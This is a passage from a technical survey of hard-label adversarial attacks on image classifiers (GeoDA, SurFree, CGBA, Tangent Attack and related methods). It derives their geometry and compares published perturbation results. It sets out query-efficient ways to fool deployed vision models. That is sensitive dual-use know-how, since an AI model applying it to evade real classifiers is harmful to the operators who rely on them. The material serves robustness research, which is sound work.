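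Minimising this sum for a fixed total number of queries gives $N_i \propto (\lambda^{-i} r_i)^{2/3}$. If the distance $r_i$ no longer changes much, each round should get $\lambda^{-2/3}$ times as many queries as the last. Rahmati and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.6$ after tests on ten images, which makes the ratio about 1.41. They also aim for about 70 queries in the first round, which gives 6 rounds for a budget of 1,000 queries, 10 for 5,000 and 14 for 20,000. With 1,000 queries, the rounds get about 60, 85, 119, 168, 236 and 332.

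The derivation does not show that this schedule is optimal in practice, because it assumes that the distance has almost settled, and the distance falls quickly in the early rounds. If the distance halved in each round, the same formula would give each round about 11% fewer queries than the last. The value of 0.6 is better seen as a setting that worked well on ten images than as a measure of curvature. If $\lambda = (r/R)^2$, this value would mean that the boundary's radius was only 1.3 times the distance to it, which is far from flat.

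The experiments support increasing the number of queries from round to round. Rahmati and colleagues compared their schedule with an equal split and with a single round that used the entire budget. Their schedule did best and the single round worst. On a flat boundary the single round should have done best, so the result is evidence that curvature affects the attack, even though the attack was derived for a flat boundary. They explain that one round leaves an error of $\lambda(r_0 - r)$ even with unlimited queries, because the normal at the first boundary point differs from the normal at the nearest one.

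### GeoDA's results

In 2020, Rahmati and colleagues compared the attacks on a ResNet-50 with 350 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The median $\ell_2$ perturbation sizes were:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3, 3, 3 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 6, 17, 42 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 6, 10, 14 |

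GeoDA had the smallest perturbations at every query budget, and restricting it to low frequencies reduced them further. Its perturbations were also the smallest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with medians of 0.053 at 1,000 queries and 0.009 at 20,000, compared with 0.062 and 0.012 for HopSkipJump.

GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump depends on whose measurements one uses. The medians Chen and colleagues reported for HopSkipJump, on different images, were smaller than GeoDA's at all three budgets.

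An appendix to the GeoDA paper lists the same three ResNet-50 medians as the main table, but for budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. The round counts of 6, 10 and 14 fit the main table's larger budgets, so the main table is probably correct. The appendix also gives medians for the deeper ResNet-101, which are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

The GeoDA paper's comparison with full-access attacks needs a correction, because the $\ell_2$ entries for DeepFool (0.026) and Carlini–Wagner (0.034) are squared distances. Liu and colleagues had reported mean squared perturbations of $1.71 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.26 \times 10^{-7}$ for these attacks on ResNet-50. Multiplying those values by 150,528, the number of values in an image, gives the two entries to rounding. The actual distances are about 0.16 and 0.18, so GeoDA's best full-space perturbation, at 20,000 queries, was about 6.6 times as large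 as DeepFool's, rather than about 40 times as the table implies.

The corrected distance allows a rough check of how much of GeoDA's remaining error comes from its inaccurate normals. If the boundary were flat and 0.16 away, the final distance would be $0.16/c$, where $c$ depends on the number of probes in the last round.

| Total queries | Probes in the last round | Expected cosine | Distance if flat | Measured median |
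|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 332 | 0.037 | 4.3 | 11.76 |
| 5,000 | about 1,500 | 0.079 | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| 20,000 | about 5,800 | 0.155 | 1.0 | 1.06 |

At 20,000 queries, the inaccurate normal alone accounts for nearly all of the gap to DeepFool. The close match is partly luck, since the value of 0.16 comes from a different set of 50 images and the calculation ignores the queries used for binary searches. At 1,000 queries, the measured distance is almost three times the prediction, probably because the ray has to travel much further and the boundary bends away from the plane over that distance.

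GeoDA had a similar early advantage in later tests on other networks, but it did not always last. Ma and colleagues measured the mean $\ell_2$ size of perturbations in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, GeoDA reached 20.1 at 2,000 queries, against 44.5 for HopSkipJump. On ViT, GeoDA was ahead at 2,000 queries, with 12.9 against HopSkipJump's 19.4, but behind at 10,000, with 6.3 against 5.6.

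This reversal may be due to how the two attacks use the normal. GeoDA replaces its whole search direction with the newest estimate, so a poor estimate late in an attack can undo earlier progress. HopSkipJump adds a limited step to its current position, so its direction combines information from many rounds.

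## Circular search paths

An attacker who searches along an arc of a circle keeps the progress of earlier rounds, as in HopSkipJump, but does not have to guess a step length. The two main attacks that do this, SurFree and CGBA, use the same arc. Sun points out that they differ only in the plane in which they draw it.

### Thales' theorem

By Thales' theorem, if the corners of a triangle lie on a circle and one side is a diameter, the angle opposite that side is a right angle.

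The attacker draws a circle whose diameter runs from the original image $x$ to the current boundary point $x_b$. In the plane of this circle, a flat boundary is a straight line through $x_b$. The line cuts the circle at a second point $p$, and by Thales's theorem the segment from $x$ to $p$ meets the line at a right angle, so $p$ is the closest point to $x$ on that line.

In the numerical example, $x = (4,-3)$ and $x_b = (0,0)$, so the circle has centre $(2,-1.5)$ and radius 2.5. It cuts the horizontal axis at $(0,0)$ and at the optimum, $(4,0)$. The attacker can find this point by moving along the circle until the label changes, without knowing the angle of the boundary.

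Let $r_t$ be the distance from $x$ to $x_b$, $u$ the unit vector from $x$ towards $x_b$, and $v$ a unit vector perpendicular to $u$ that fixes the plane. The point of the arc seen from $x$ at an angle $\theta$ to $u$ is

$$p(\theta) = x + r_t\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v), \qquad 0^\circ \le \theta \le 90^\circ.$$

The arc starts at $x_b$ and ends at $x$. The point at angle $\theta$ on the arc is at distance $r_t\cos\theta$ from $x$. In the example, the label changes at 53.1 degrees, where the distance is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

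*Rewriting the Budget* uses this formula for both attacks and adapts the search to cases where queries that return the original label count more heavily against the query budget. If they count $c$ times as much as other queries, the search divides the remaining arc in the ratio $1:c$ instead of in half, with the shorter part at the adversarial end.

### What the arc guarantees

The arc crosses the boundary whatever the boundary's shape, because it starts on the adversarial side and ends at the original image. Since $\cos\theta$ never exceeds 1, no point on the arc is farther from $x$ than $x_b$. A round therefore cannot make the perturbation larger. GeoDA's ray, by contrast, can miss the adversarial region or reach it at a point farther from $x$ than $x_b$.

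Reza and colleagues say this guarantees a smaller perturbation, which is slightly too strong. Because $x_b$ is itself at the boundary, the label changes at once if the arc leaves towards the wrong side, and the search returns $x_b$. The straight line from $x_b$ to $x$ also crosses the boundary and never moves away from $x$, but searching it again does not reduce the perturbation.

The gain from each round depends on the boundary's shape. On a curved boundary, the second crossing is no longer the nearest point, but it is usually close. The table shows results for the earlier test repeated on circular boundaries with a radius of 10 and a shortest distance of 3, using exact normals.

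| Boundary | Start | Ray, round 1 | Ray, round 2 | Arc, round 1 | Arc, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wraps around the input | 4.55 | 3.18 | 3.017 | 3.06 | 3.002 |
| Bulges toward the input | 5.54 | 3.37 | 3.036 | 3.06 | 3.001 |

A short calculation shows why the arc does better. Let $s_t$ be the sideways distance of the current point from the nearest one, $r$ the shortest distance and $\kappa$ the curvature, positive for a boundary that wraps around the input. The chord from the old point to the new one is tilted by about $\tfrac12\kappa(s_t + s_{t+1})$, and the line from $x$ to the new point is tilted by about $s_{t+1}/r$. By Thales' theorem the two are perpendicular, so these tilts are equal, and

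$$s_{t+1} = \frac{\kappa r}{2 - \kappa r}\,s_t.$$

For a ray along the normal, the factor is $\kappa r$, so the ray search diverged in the earlier example, where $r = 3$ and the bulge had radius 2. The arc's factor is between −1 and 0 on a bulging boundary, however sharp the bulge, and it is below 1 on a wrapping boundary because $\kappa r$ cannot exceed 1 at the nearest point. In the earlier example, the arc search goes from 3.02 to 3.003 and then 3.001.

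Reza and colleagues make the same comparison on a parabola that bulges toward the input, with its tip at a distance $h$. They start where the line from the original image just touches the parabola. If that line is at 45 degrees to the parabola's axis, a ray along the exact normal arrives at another point at the same distance, $2.83h$, and the search makes no progress. The arc reaches $1.12h$. (One term of their printed equation has the wrong sign, but the solution is correct.)

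### When the plane misses part of the normal

In two dimensions, the arc finds the best point even if the attacker has no estimate of the normal. In an image space, the plane matters, because the true normal $w$ usually lies mostly outside it. Let $w_P$ be the projection of $w$ onto the search plane. Inside the plane a flat boundary is a line at a distance of $r/\|w_P\|$ from the original image, so that is the new perturbation size:

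$$r_{t+1} = \frac{r}{\|w_P\|}, \qquad \|w_P\|^2 = (w\cdot u)^2 + (w\cdot v)^2.$$

The first term is already known in principle. On a flat boundary, $w \cdot u = r/r_t$ is the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the normal, so each round adds $(w\cdot v)^2$ to the square of that cosine. A poor choice of $v$ adds little, but it doesn't undo earlier progress.

The following table compares three uses of the same estimated normal in the numerical example, where the current distance is 5 and the optimum is 3. It assumes that the error in the estimate is perpendicular to both $w$ and $u$, which is nearly true of random errors in high dimensions.

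| Cosine of the estimate with the true normal | Ray along the estimate | Step of length 1, then back | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 5.08 | 5.00 |

HopSkipJump's step and the line back to the original both lie in the arc's plane, so on a flat boundary no step length can give a better result than the arc. But a well-chosen step can come very close, as the middle row shows, so the arc's main benefit is that it provides the right step length in every round. In the earlier example of an attack's first step, HopSkipJump reduces the distance from 40 to 31.4 and the arc reduces it to 31.2, while a ray along the estimate would increase it to 50.

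### SurFree: planes chosen at random

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) draws $v$ at random and searches the resulting plane, without using any queries to estimate the boundary's normal.

They arrived at the circle by a different argument. Suppose the attacker wants to cut the distance to $(1-\alpha)\,r_t$ with a single query and has to choose the angle $\theta$. Let $\psi$ be the unknown angle between $u$ and the boundary's normal within the plane. On a flat boundary the query is adversarial if

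$$\tan\psi \;\ge\; \frac{1 - (1-\alpha)\cos\theta}{(1-\alpha)\sin\theta}.$$

The attacker controls everything on the right side of the condition. For any reduction the attacker hopes for, that side is smallest when $\cos\theta = 1-\alpha$, which puts the query on the circle, so the point on the circle is the most likely to be adversarial. There the right side equals $\tan\theta$, and the condition becomes $\theta \le \psi$. If one angle succeeds, every smaller angle does too, so the attacker can use a binary search.

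One round works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction and remove its components along $u$ and along up to 100 previous directions. The result, scaled to length 1, is $v$.
2. Query the arc at $\theta_{\max}$ and $-\theta_{\max}$, then at two thirds and one third of that angle on each side, and stop at the first adversarial image.
3. If all six queries fail, give up the direction, reduce $\theta_{\max}$ by 2% and start again.
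4. Otherwise, bisect between the successful angle and the next larger one, with at most ten queries, and raise $\theta_{\max}$ by about 2%.

The search includes negative angles because a random $v$ is as likely to point away from the adversarial side as towards it. The limit $\theta_{\max}$ starts at 30 degrees and adapts because the useful angles shrink as the attack advances. With a perturbation size of 40 and a flat boundary at a distance of 0.16 (roughly what gradient attacks find on a ResNet-50), a typical random plane of the full image space allows an angle of about 33 degrees, which cuts the size by 16%. At a size of 4, the angle is 3.7 degrees and the cut is 0.2%.

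Maho and colleagues also proved that, on a flat boundary, going through a full set of perpendicular directions reaches the nearest boundary point. This follows from the formula for $\|w_P\|$, since the squared components of $w$ along all the directions add up to 1. An ImageNet image has 150,527 such directions, so the result has little relevance to a budget of a few thousand queries.

The choice of random directions matters more than this theory suggests. SurFree divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and applies the DCT to each block. It keeps half the coefficients and gives each a random value of −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by an amount that grows with the size of that coefficient in the original image. This concentrates the change where the image already has texture. On a ResNet-18, the mean perturbation after 1,000 queries was 17.2 with random pixel changes, 15.4 with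 half the coefficients of a DCT of the whole image, and 10.2 with the full scheme described here.

An optional refinement corrects for the boundary's curvature. It finds a third boundary point halfway between the two known angles, fits a parabola to the three distances and searches along the direction where the parabola is lowest. On handwritten digits, the improvement did not justify the queries used by the two extra binary searches, so the flat approximation was good enough for quick progress there.

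The main test used 350 ImageNet photographs and gave every attack the same starting image. The table shows the share of images whose perturbation size fell to 10 or below.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

SurFree's lead is largest at 500 queries and small at 2,000. QEBA overtakes it at about 3,750 queries, and at 10,000 the mean sizes are 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree. With a whole-picture DCT, which GeoDA and QEBA also use, SurFree stays ahead only up to about 800 queries, so part of its advantage comes from the blocks rather than from avoiding normals.

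### CGBA: the plane that contains the estimated normal

CGBA also searches along an arc, but it goes back to estimating the normal to the boundary. In round $t$ it estimates the normal $\hat w$ at the current boundary point with $30\sqrt{t}$ probes, then searches the arc on the side of $\hat w$ in the plane that contains $\hat w$ and $u$. It queries the arc at 45 degrees, then at 67.5, 78.75 and so on, halving the remaining angle to the original image each time, until a query returns the original label. Then it bisects the arc between that point and $x_b$ to a tolerance of 0.0001. With a perturbation size of 10, bisecting a 45-degree arc takes about 17 queries.

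The attack uses $\hat w$ only to choose the plane, so it tolerates error in $\hat w$. Sun used 100 extra queries per round on a CIFAR-10 classifier to measure the boundary's normal within the search plane. This normal differed from $\hat w$ by about 48 degrees when $\hat w$ was estimated with 10 queries, and by about 38 degrees with 40. A ray along $\hat w$ would start with this error, but the arc search finds the correct angle by itself.

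Reza and colleagues compared the two searches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They estimated the normal at the first boundary point with different numbers of queries and then searched once, along either the ray or the arc. Both searches did better with more accurate normals, and the arc gave much smaller perturbations throughout.

### Are estimated normals worth their queries?

Maho and colleagues argue against spending queries on probes around a boundary point. An attack's best image does not improve during probing, so a plot of perturbation size against queries shows long plateaus. They also observe that the number of probes does not affect how fast HopSkipJump converges, because using fewer makes each improvement smaller but allows more improvements for the same number of queries. Their own attack therefore uses no probes.

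The formula for $\|w_P\|$ lets one compare the two kinds of plane. A random direction in $n$ dimensions adds $1/n$ on average to the squared cosine. By Ma and colleagues' formula for mutually perpendicular probes, a direction estimated from $N$ of them adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(N-1) + 1\right).$$

For large $N$ this is about $0.64N/n$, so the gain per probe hardly depends on $N$, which agrees with the observation about HopSkipJump. But the attack also has to search each plane. CGBA's first round gains about $19.5/n$ for 30 probes and about 18 search queries, or $0.4/n$ per query. SurFree uses six queries on a failed plane. If it also averages six over all planes, it gains at most $0.17/n$ per query, because each search covers one direction instead of thirty. Far from the optimum, the perturbation size is inversely proportional to the square root of the accumulated gain, so CGBA's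 should be about 1.6 times smaller. The trend that Maho and colleagues noticed does not continue down to zero probes, because the searches then use up the whole query budget.

This arithmetic holds for a flat boundary and for two attacks in the same subspace. Reza and colleagues report such a comparison for 100 images, restricting both attacks to low frequencies. The entries are median $\ell_2$ sizes.

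| Dimensions searched | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |

At 10,000 queries, CGBA's perturbations are 1.4 to 1.9 times smaller than SurFree's, close to the prediction. At 1,000 queries, the result depends on the subspace, and in the largest one SurFree's perturbations are smaller. The formula predicts that both attacks should gain equally from a smaller subspace, but SurFree's results hardly change, and neither paper explains why.

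Other tests also favour SurFree when queries are few. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, its median at 1,000 queries was 0.493, against 0.498 for CGBA. SurFree stayed ahead with more queries in a 2026 test on a ResNet-50 in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It succeeded on 26% of images within 1,000 queries and 52% within 5,000, compared with 18% and 34% for CGBA. These results are hard to reconcile with the medians from CGBA's own paper, and the discrepancy may be partly due to how each paper set up its baselines.

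So CGBA's argument that estimating the normal is worth the queries holds for budgets of several thousand queries and a well-chosen subspace. Random planes remain competitive below about 1,000 queries, the range for which Maho and colleagues designed their attack.

### Narrow target regions

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if it produces any of the 999 wrong labels, and the regions for those labels together surround the original image. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular label, which may span only a small angle as seen from the original image, with other wrong labels on either side.

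Reza and colleagues plotted this for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. They estimated the normal at the first boundary point with 400 queries, then swept the search direction through the plane and marked where the adversarial region began. The untargeted plots show a gently curved line with a broad adversarial region behind it, while the targeted plots show a narrow, sharply curved region. Five pairs of images is a small sample, but Sun found the same contrast with 50 pairs. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, with perturbation sizes between 30 and 40, the typical curvature in the search plane was about 60 times as high for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones.

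The arc still crosses the boundary of a narrow region, but soon after leaving $x_b$. The angle there is small, so $\cos\theta$ is close to 1 and the gain is slight. If the region ends 5 degrees from the current direction, the round removes 0.4% of the distance.

CGBA-H, the variant for targeted attacks, starts from the other end of the arc's useful range than CGBA, which begins at large angles and looks for a point that is *not* adversarial. CGBA-H looks for an adversarial point by querying the arc at $\theta_t/2$, $\theta_t/4$, $\theta_t/8$ and so on, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between $u$ and the estimated normal. It moves back towards $x_b$ until it gets the target label, then runs an ordinary binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image. Its search along the arc stops inside the target region, where there may be room to move closer to the original image,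 while CGBA stops at the edge where the arc leaves the region.

Suppose the target region in the numerical example is a disc of radius 1 centred at $(4,1)$, so that the nearest adversarial point is still $(4,0)$, at distance 3. The attack is at $(3.2, 0.4)$, at distance 3.49, and has the exact normal. A ray along the normal misses the disc. CGBA's arc leaves the disc at 23.1 degrees, at a distance of 3.21. CGBA-H tests 33.2 degrees, which fails, and then 16.6 degrees, which succeeds. The straight line from there crosses the disc's boundary at a distance of 3.02.

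On a flat boundary the order reverses, and CGBA does better than CGBA-H. In the original example, CGBA reaches a distance of 3 in one round, while CGBA-H accepts its first angle, 26.6 degrees, and reaches 3.35. HopSkipJump reaches the same distance as CGBA-H with a step of length 5, because a step as long as the current distance also halves the angle to the normal. CGBA-H is similar to HopSkipJump in this respect, but it tests its candidate on the arc and tries a large angle first in every round.

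### Results on ResNet-50

Reza and colleagues measured these median $\ell_2$ sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for the targeted ones.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree, untargeted | 8.44 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA, untargeted | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H, untargeted | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
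| CGBA, targeted | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

The two variants perform almost equally well in untargeted attacks, as would be expected if the useful angles are small and the boundary is nearly flat. CGBA-H has a slight lead at 1,000 queries. Reza and colleagues suggest that a boundary looks more curved from the original image when the boundary point is still far away.

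In targeted attacks, CGBA-H is far ahead of CGBA, especially between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The gap narrows by 20,000 queries, when the perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and therefore wider target regions, CGBA overtakes CGBA-H once the query budget is large, and it does so by 7,500 queries on one of the two networks. This supports the explanation that narrow target regions, rather than targeted attacks as such, make the full arc search inefficient.

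The table has no targeted result for SurFree because Reza and colleagues treated it as an untargeted attack. But the SurFree paper also describes starting a targeted attack from an image of the target class, and Ma and colleagues tested this against a ViT. SurFree reached a mean of 30.1 after 5,000 queries and 9.2 after 20,000, compared with 23.9 and 8.9 for HopSkipJump. Random planes therefore seem a poor choice for targeted attacks, at least until late in the attack.

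A better starting image also helps. A binary search towards one random photograph of the target class took about 20 queries and gave a first perturbation of about 85. Reza and colleagues tried 50 photographs and ran a new binary search only when one was still adversarial at the best distance so far. This took about 110 more queries and reduced the first perturbation by more than 30.

Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack tries to reduce the perturbation further within each plane. After the arc search finds a second boundary point, the attack considers all the circles through the old and new points. Each circle has a point nearest to the original image, and these points form a new path, which the attack then searches. If the boundary is an arc of one of these circles, the path crosses it at the boundary's nearest point to the original image. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet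 images, the mean perturbation size after 1,000 queries was 62.8, against 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. The improvement over CGBA-H is under 2%, so most of the improvement over CGBA comes from what CGBA-H already does.

### The arc in a latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, moves CGBA's search from pixel space to the latent space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them. The encoder $E$ turns an image into a latent code, and the decoder serves as the generator $G$ that the attack uses to estimate the normal. The attack draws the arc between the original image's code $z_s = E(x)$ and the code of the current boundary point.

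Decoders restore images imperfectly, and an attack that submitted $G(z)$ would submit a blurred picture. The method therefore adds only the *difference* between two decoded images to the original:

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

At $z = z_s$ this equals $x$ exactly, so the decoder's errors largely cancel. The "chords" in the title are these differences, which connect two points on the curved surface of images the decoder can produce.

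When the search follows an arc through a decoder's input codes instead of through pixels, the path still crosses the decision boundary because it connects an adversarial image to the original one. But the arc limits the distance between codes, and the decoder does not preserve distances, so a step that brings the codes closer may increase the change in the pixels.

The paper also states that using differences doubles the number of available dimensions, from $k$ to $2k$. Its theorem gives $2k$ as an upper limit for the set of differences between *any* two decoded images. But in an attack on one image, $z_s$ is fixed, so the possible perturbations are a shifted copy of the decoder's output, which has at most $k$ dimensions.

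The ViT results are the most informative, because there the paper's figures for CGBA are similar to those Reza and colleagues reported. (On ResNet-50 they are several times worse.) The median $\ell_2$ sizes were:

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA, untargeted | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Latent Geometric Chords, untargeted | 8.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 49.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
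| Latent Geometric Chords, targeted | 42.3 | 10.7 | 5.6 |

In untargeted attacks, the latent search starts faster than CGBA but soon falls behind, perhaps because the decoder cannot produce the smallest perturbations. Its changes may still be harder to see. After 10,000 queries, they scored 0.010 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference on which 0 means identical, while CGBA's changes, though smaller, scored 0.019.

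In targeted attacks it is ahead at all three budgets. The full arc search also does better here than the paper's own version of CGBA-H, whose medians were 46.7, 17.0 and 8.5. The opposite happens with pixels, so target regions may be less narrow in latent coordinates.

The starting point could account for part of the advantage in targeted attacks. If the code of the target photograph does not produce the target label, the attack adjusts the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. The paper does not name the classifier used to compute this loss. If that classifier is the victim, the attack starts with information that a hard-label attacker does not have.

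## Tangents to a hemisphere and to a semi-ellipsoid

CGBA-H tests a point on an arc and then searches the straight line from that point to the original image. Tangent Attack, introduced two years earlier, uses almost the same search but is based on a different idea. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) kept HopSkipJump's loop and replaced only the step along the normal. They looked for the point within a fixed distance of the current boundary point that leads to the smallest perturbation.

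The hemisphere and semi-ellipsoid in this attack are search regions, not models of the decision boundary. The hemisphere is centred on the current boundary point, with its flat face on the boundary and its dome extending into the adversarial side. Ma and colleagues call it "an estimation of the safe region", meaning the images they expect to be adversarial. They assume that the boundary is flat, as GeoDA does. They designed the semi-ellipsoid for curved boundaries. It changes which points the attack may test but does not describe how the boundary curves.

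### The best point within a fixed radius

The argument has three premises: the boundary is flat, the attacker knows its normal vector $w$, and the attacker may move at most a distance $R$ from the boundary point $x_b$. A binary search along the line from the chosen point $k$ to the original image $x$ finds the next boundary point.

Let $r_t$ be the current perturbation size, $r$ the shortest distance to the boundary and $\varphi$ the angle between $w$ and the direction from $x$ to $k$. The line from $x$ to $k$ crosses the boundary at distance $r/\cos\varphi$ from $x$, so the attacker wants $\varphi$ as small as possible.

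Seen from $x$, the ball of radius $R$ around $x_b$ fills a cone. The cone's axis points to $x_b$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with $w$, where $\cos\theta = r/r_t$. Its half-angle is $\arcsin(R/r_t)$. No direction inside the cone can be closer to $w$ than the difference between these two angles:

$$\varphi \ge \theta - \arcsin\frac{R}{r_t}.$$

Only one direction attains this minimum. It turns from the axis straight towards $w$, so it stays in the plane that contains $w$, $x$ and $x_b$, and it lies on the edge of the cone, where the line just touches the ball. The best $k$ is therefore the tangent point in that plane, and the new perturbation size is

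$$r_{t+1} = \frac{r}{\cos\left(\theta - \arcsin(R/r_t)\right)}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove the same result by reflection. They reflect any candidate point across the plane and show that the midpoint between the point and its reflection is still in the hemisphere and gives a distance at least as small. This leaves a two-dimensional problem, which they solve by comparing angles.

The plane matters because a ball in three or more dimensions has infinitely many tangent lines through $x$. In a three-dimensional version of the numerical example, the original image is $(4, 0, -3)$, the boundary is the plane of height 0, and $R = 1$. The tangent points form a circle. The two on the boundary, at $(0.25, \pm 0.97, 0)$, give a distance of 4.90, while the highest gives 4.01.

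The theorem also requires $R$ to be no larger than the sideways distance $a = \sqrt{r_t^2 - r^2}$ between $x_b$ and the boundary point nearest to $x$. If $R$ is larger, the tangent point falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

### The closed form

A tangent line is perpendicular to the radius at the point where it touches the ball. With $x_b$ as the origin, this means that $k \cdot (x - k) = 0$. Since $k$ has length $R$, it follows that $k \cdot x = R^2$.

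Let $v$ be the unit vector along the boundary from $x_b$ towards the point nearest to $x$. In the plane of $v$ and $w$, the original image has coordinates $(a, -r)$, and the two conditions on $k = (k_1, k_2)$ are

$$a k_1 - r k_2 = R^2, \qquad k_1^2 + k_2^2 = R^2.$$

The solution on the adversarial side is

$$k_1 = \frac{R\left(Ra + r\sqrt{r_t^2 - R^2}\right)}{r_t^2}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{R\left(a\sqrt{r_t^2 - R^2} - Rr\right)}{r_t^2}.$$

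The image to query is $x_b + k_1 v + k_2 w$. Ma and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from three angles.

In the two-dimensional example, $a = 4$, $r = 3$ and $r_t = 5$. With $R = 1$ the tangent point is $(0.75, 0.66)$, and the line from there to the original image crosses the boundary at $(1.34, 0)$. The new distance is 4.01, compared with 4.24 for HopSkipJump's step of the same length and 3 for the exact projection.

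Since the angle at $k$ is a right angle, by Thales' theorem $k$ lies on the circle whose diameter runs from $x$ to $x_b$. SurFree and CGBA search an arc of this circle. Tangent Attack tests the point on this arc at an angle of $\arcsin(R/r_t)$ to the current direction. It differs geometrically from CGBA-H mainly in how it chooses the angle.

### The radius-halving loop

Tangent Attack estimates the normal and returns to the boundary just as HopSkipJump does. Between these two steps in round $t$, it first sets $R = r_t/\sqrt{t}$, the same length that HopSkipJump tries first, and queries the tangent point. If that point is not adversarial, the attack halves $R$ and queries the new tangent point.

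In the first round, the starting radius equals the current distance, so the formula gives the original image, and that query always fails. After that, each halving of the radius takes one query and roughly halves the angle by which the search direction turns.

The radius limit makes the attack slower than a full projection when the boundary is flat and the normal is exact. These are the distances after one round in the shared example:

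| Radius or step length | Tangent point | Step along the normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.46 |

When the radius equals the sideways distance of 4, the tangent point is the nearest boundary point. With the radius fixed at 1, the overall distance after each of three rounds is 4.01, 3.37 and 3.05, compared with 4.24, 3.75 and 3.44 for HopSkipJump. Each tangent step reduces the sideways distance by at least 1, while each step along the normal removes only a quarter of what remains.

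In return, the attacker has to rely on the boundary being flat only within the distance $R$. The point $k$ lies $\sqrt{r_t^2 - R^2}$ from the original image, which is always less than $r_t$. So if $k$ is adversarial, the round will reduce the perturbation, regardless of the boundary's shape or the accuracy of the estimated normal.

HopSkipJump has no such guarantee. In the example, when the estimated normal has a cosine of 0.02 to the true one, HopSkipJump's step of length 1 increases the distance from 5 to 5.08. With the same estimate, Tangent Attack's tangent points at radii 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 all fail, and the one at 0.0625 succeeds. Tangent Attack therefore wastes four queries and barely reduces the distance, but it does not increase it.

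### The semi-ellipsoid

A tangent point is shifted towards the original image, so it is closer to the boundary than the end of HopSkipJump's step. In the example, the tangent point is 0.66 above the boundary, and the end of HopSkipJump's step is 1 above it. If the boundary rises on that side, the tangent point may no longer be adversarial.

Ma and colleagues describe the troublesome case as a boundary that curves "upward" in a drawing where the original image lies below it. The adversarial side is then locally convex, so the boundary bulges toward the input. If the boundary wraps around the input instead, it curves away from the tangent point, which stays on the adversarial side. An attack can encounter either case, depending on its search plane, since Paiton and colleagues found curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they measured.

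The simplest remedy is to keep halving $R$, but this can make the steps very short. To avoid that, Ma and colleagues' Generalized Tangent Attack replaces the hemisphere with a semi-ellipsoid of height $L$ along the normal and half-width $S$ along the boundary. It sets $L$ the same way as $R$ and fixes the ratio $L/S$ at a value above 1, which makes the semi-ellipsoid tall and narrow.

The best point is again in the plane of the normal and the original image, where the region's edge is part of the ellipse

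$$\frac{k_1^2}{S^2} + \frac{k_2^2}{L^2} = 1.$$

Differentiating this equation gives the slope of the tangent line at $k$, which is $-k_1L^2/(k_2S^2)$. The line must pass through the original image at $(a, -r)$, so

$$-r - k_2 = -\frac{k_1 L^2}{k_2 S^2}\,(a - k_1).$$

Multiplying out and using the equation of the ellipse reduces this to

$$\frac{a k_1}{S^2} - \frac{r k_2}{L^2} = 1.$$

Solving the two equations gives

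$$k_2 = \frac{L^2\left(a\sqrt{L^2a^2 + S^2r^2 - L^2S^2} - S^2 r\right)}{L^2a^2 + S^2r^2}, \qquad k_1 = \frac{S^2\,(L^2 + r k_2)}{L^2 a}.$$

The published system of equations has $S$ and $L$ where the equation of the ellipse needs $S^2$ and $L^2$, but this is a misprint, since the solution is correct. When $S = L = R$, the formula gives the hemisphere's tangent point. When $L/S$ grows without limit, $k$ approaches $(0, L)$, the end of HopSkipJump's step. The semi-ellipsoid version therefore lies between Tangent Attack and HopSkipJump, and $L/S$ determines how close it is to each.

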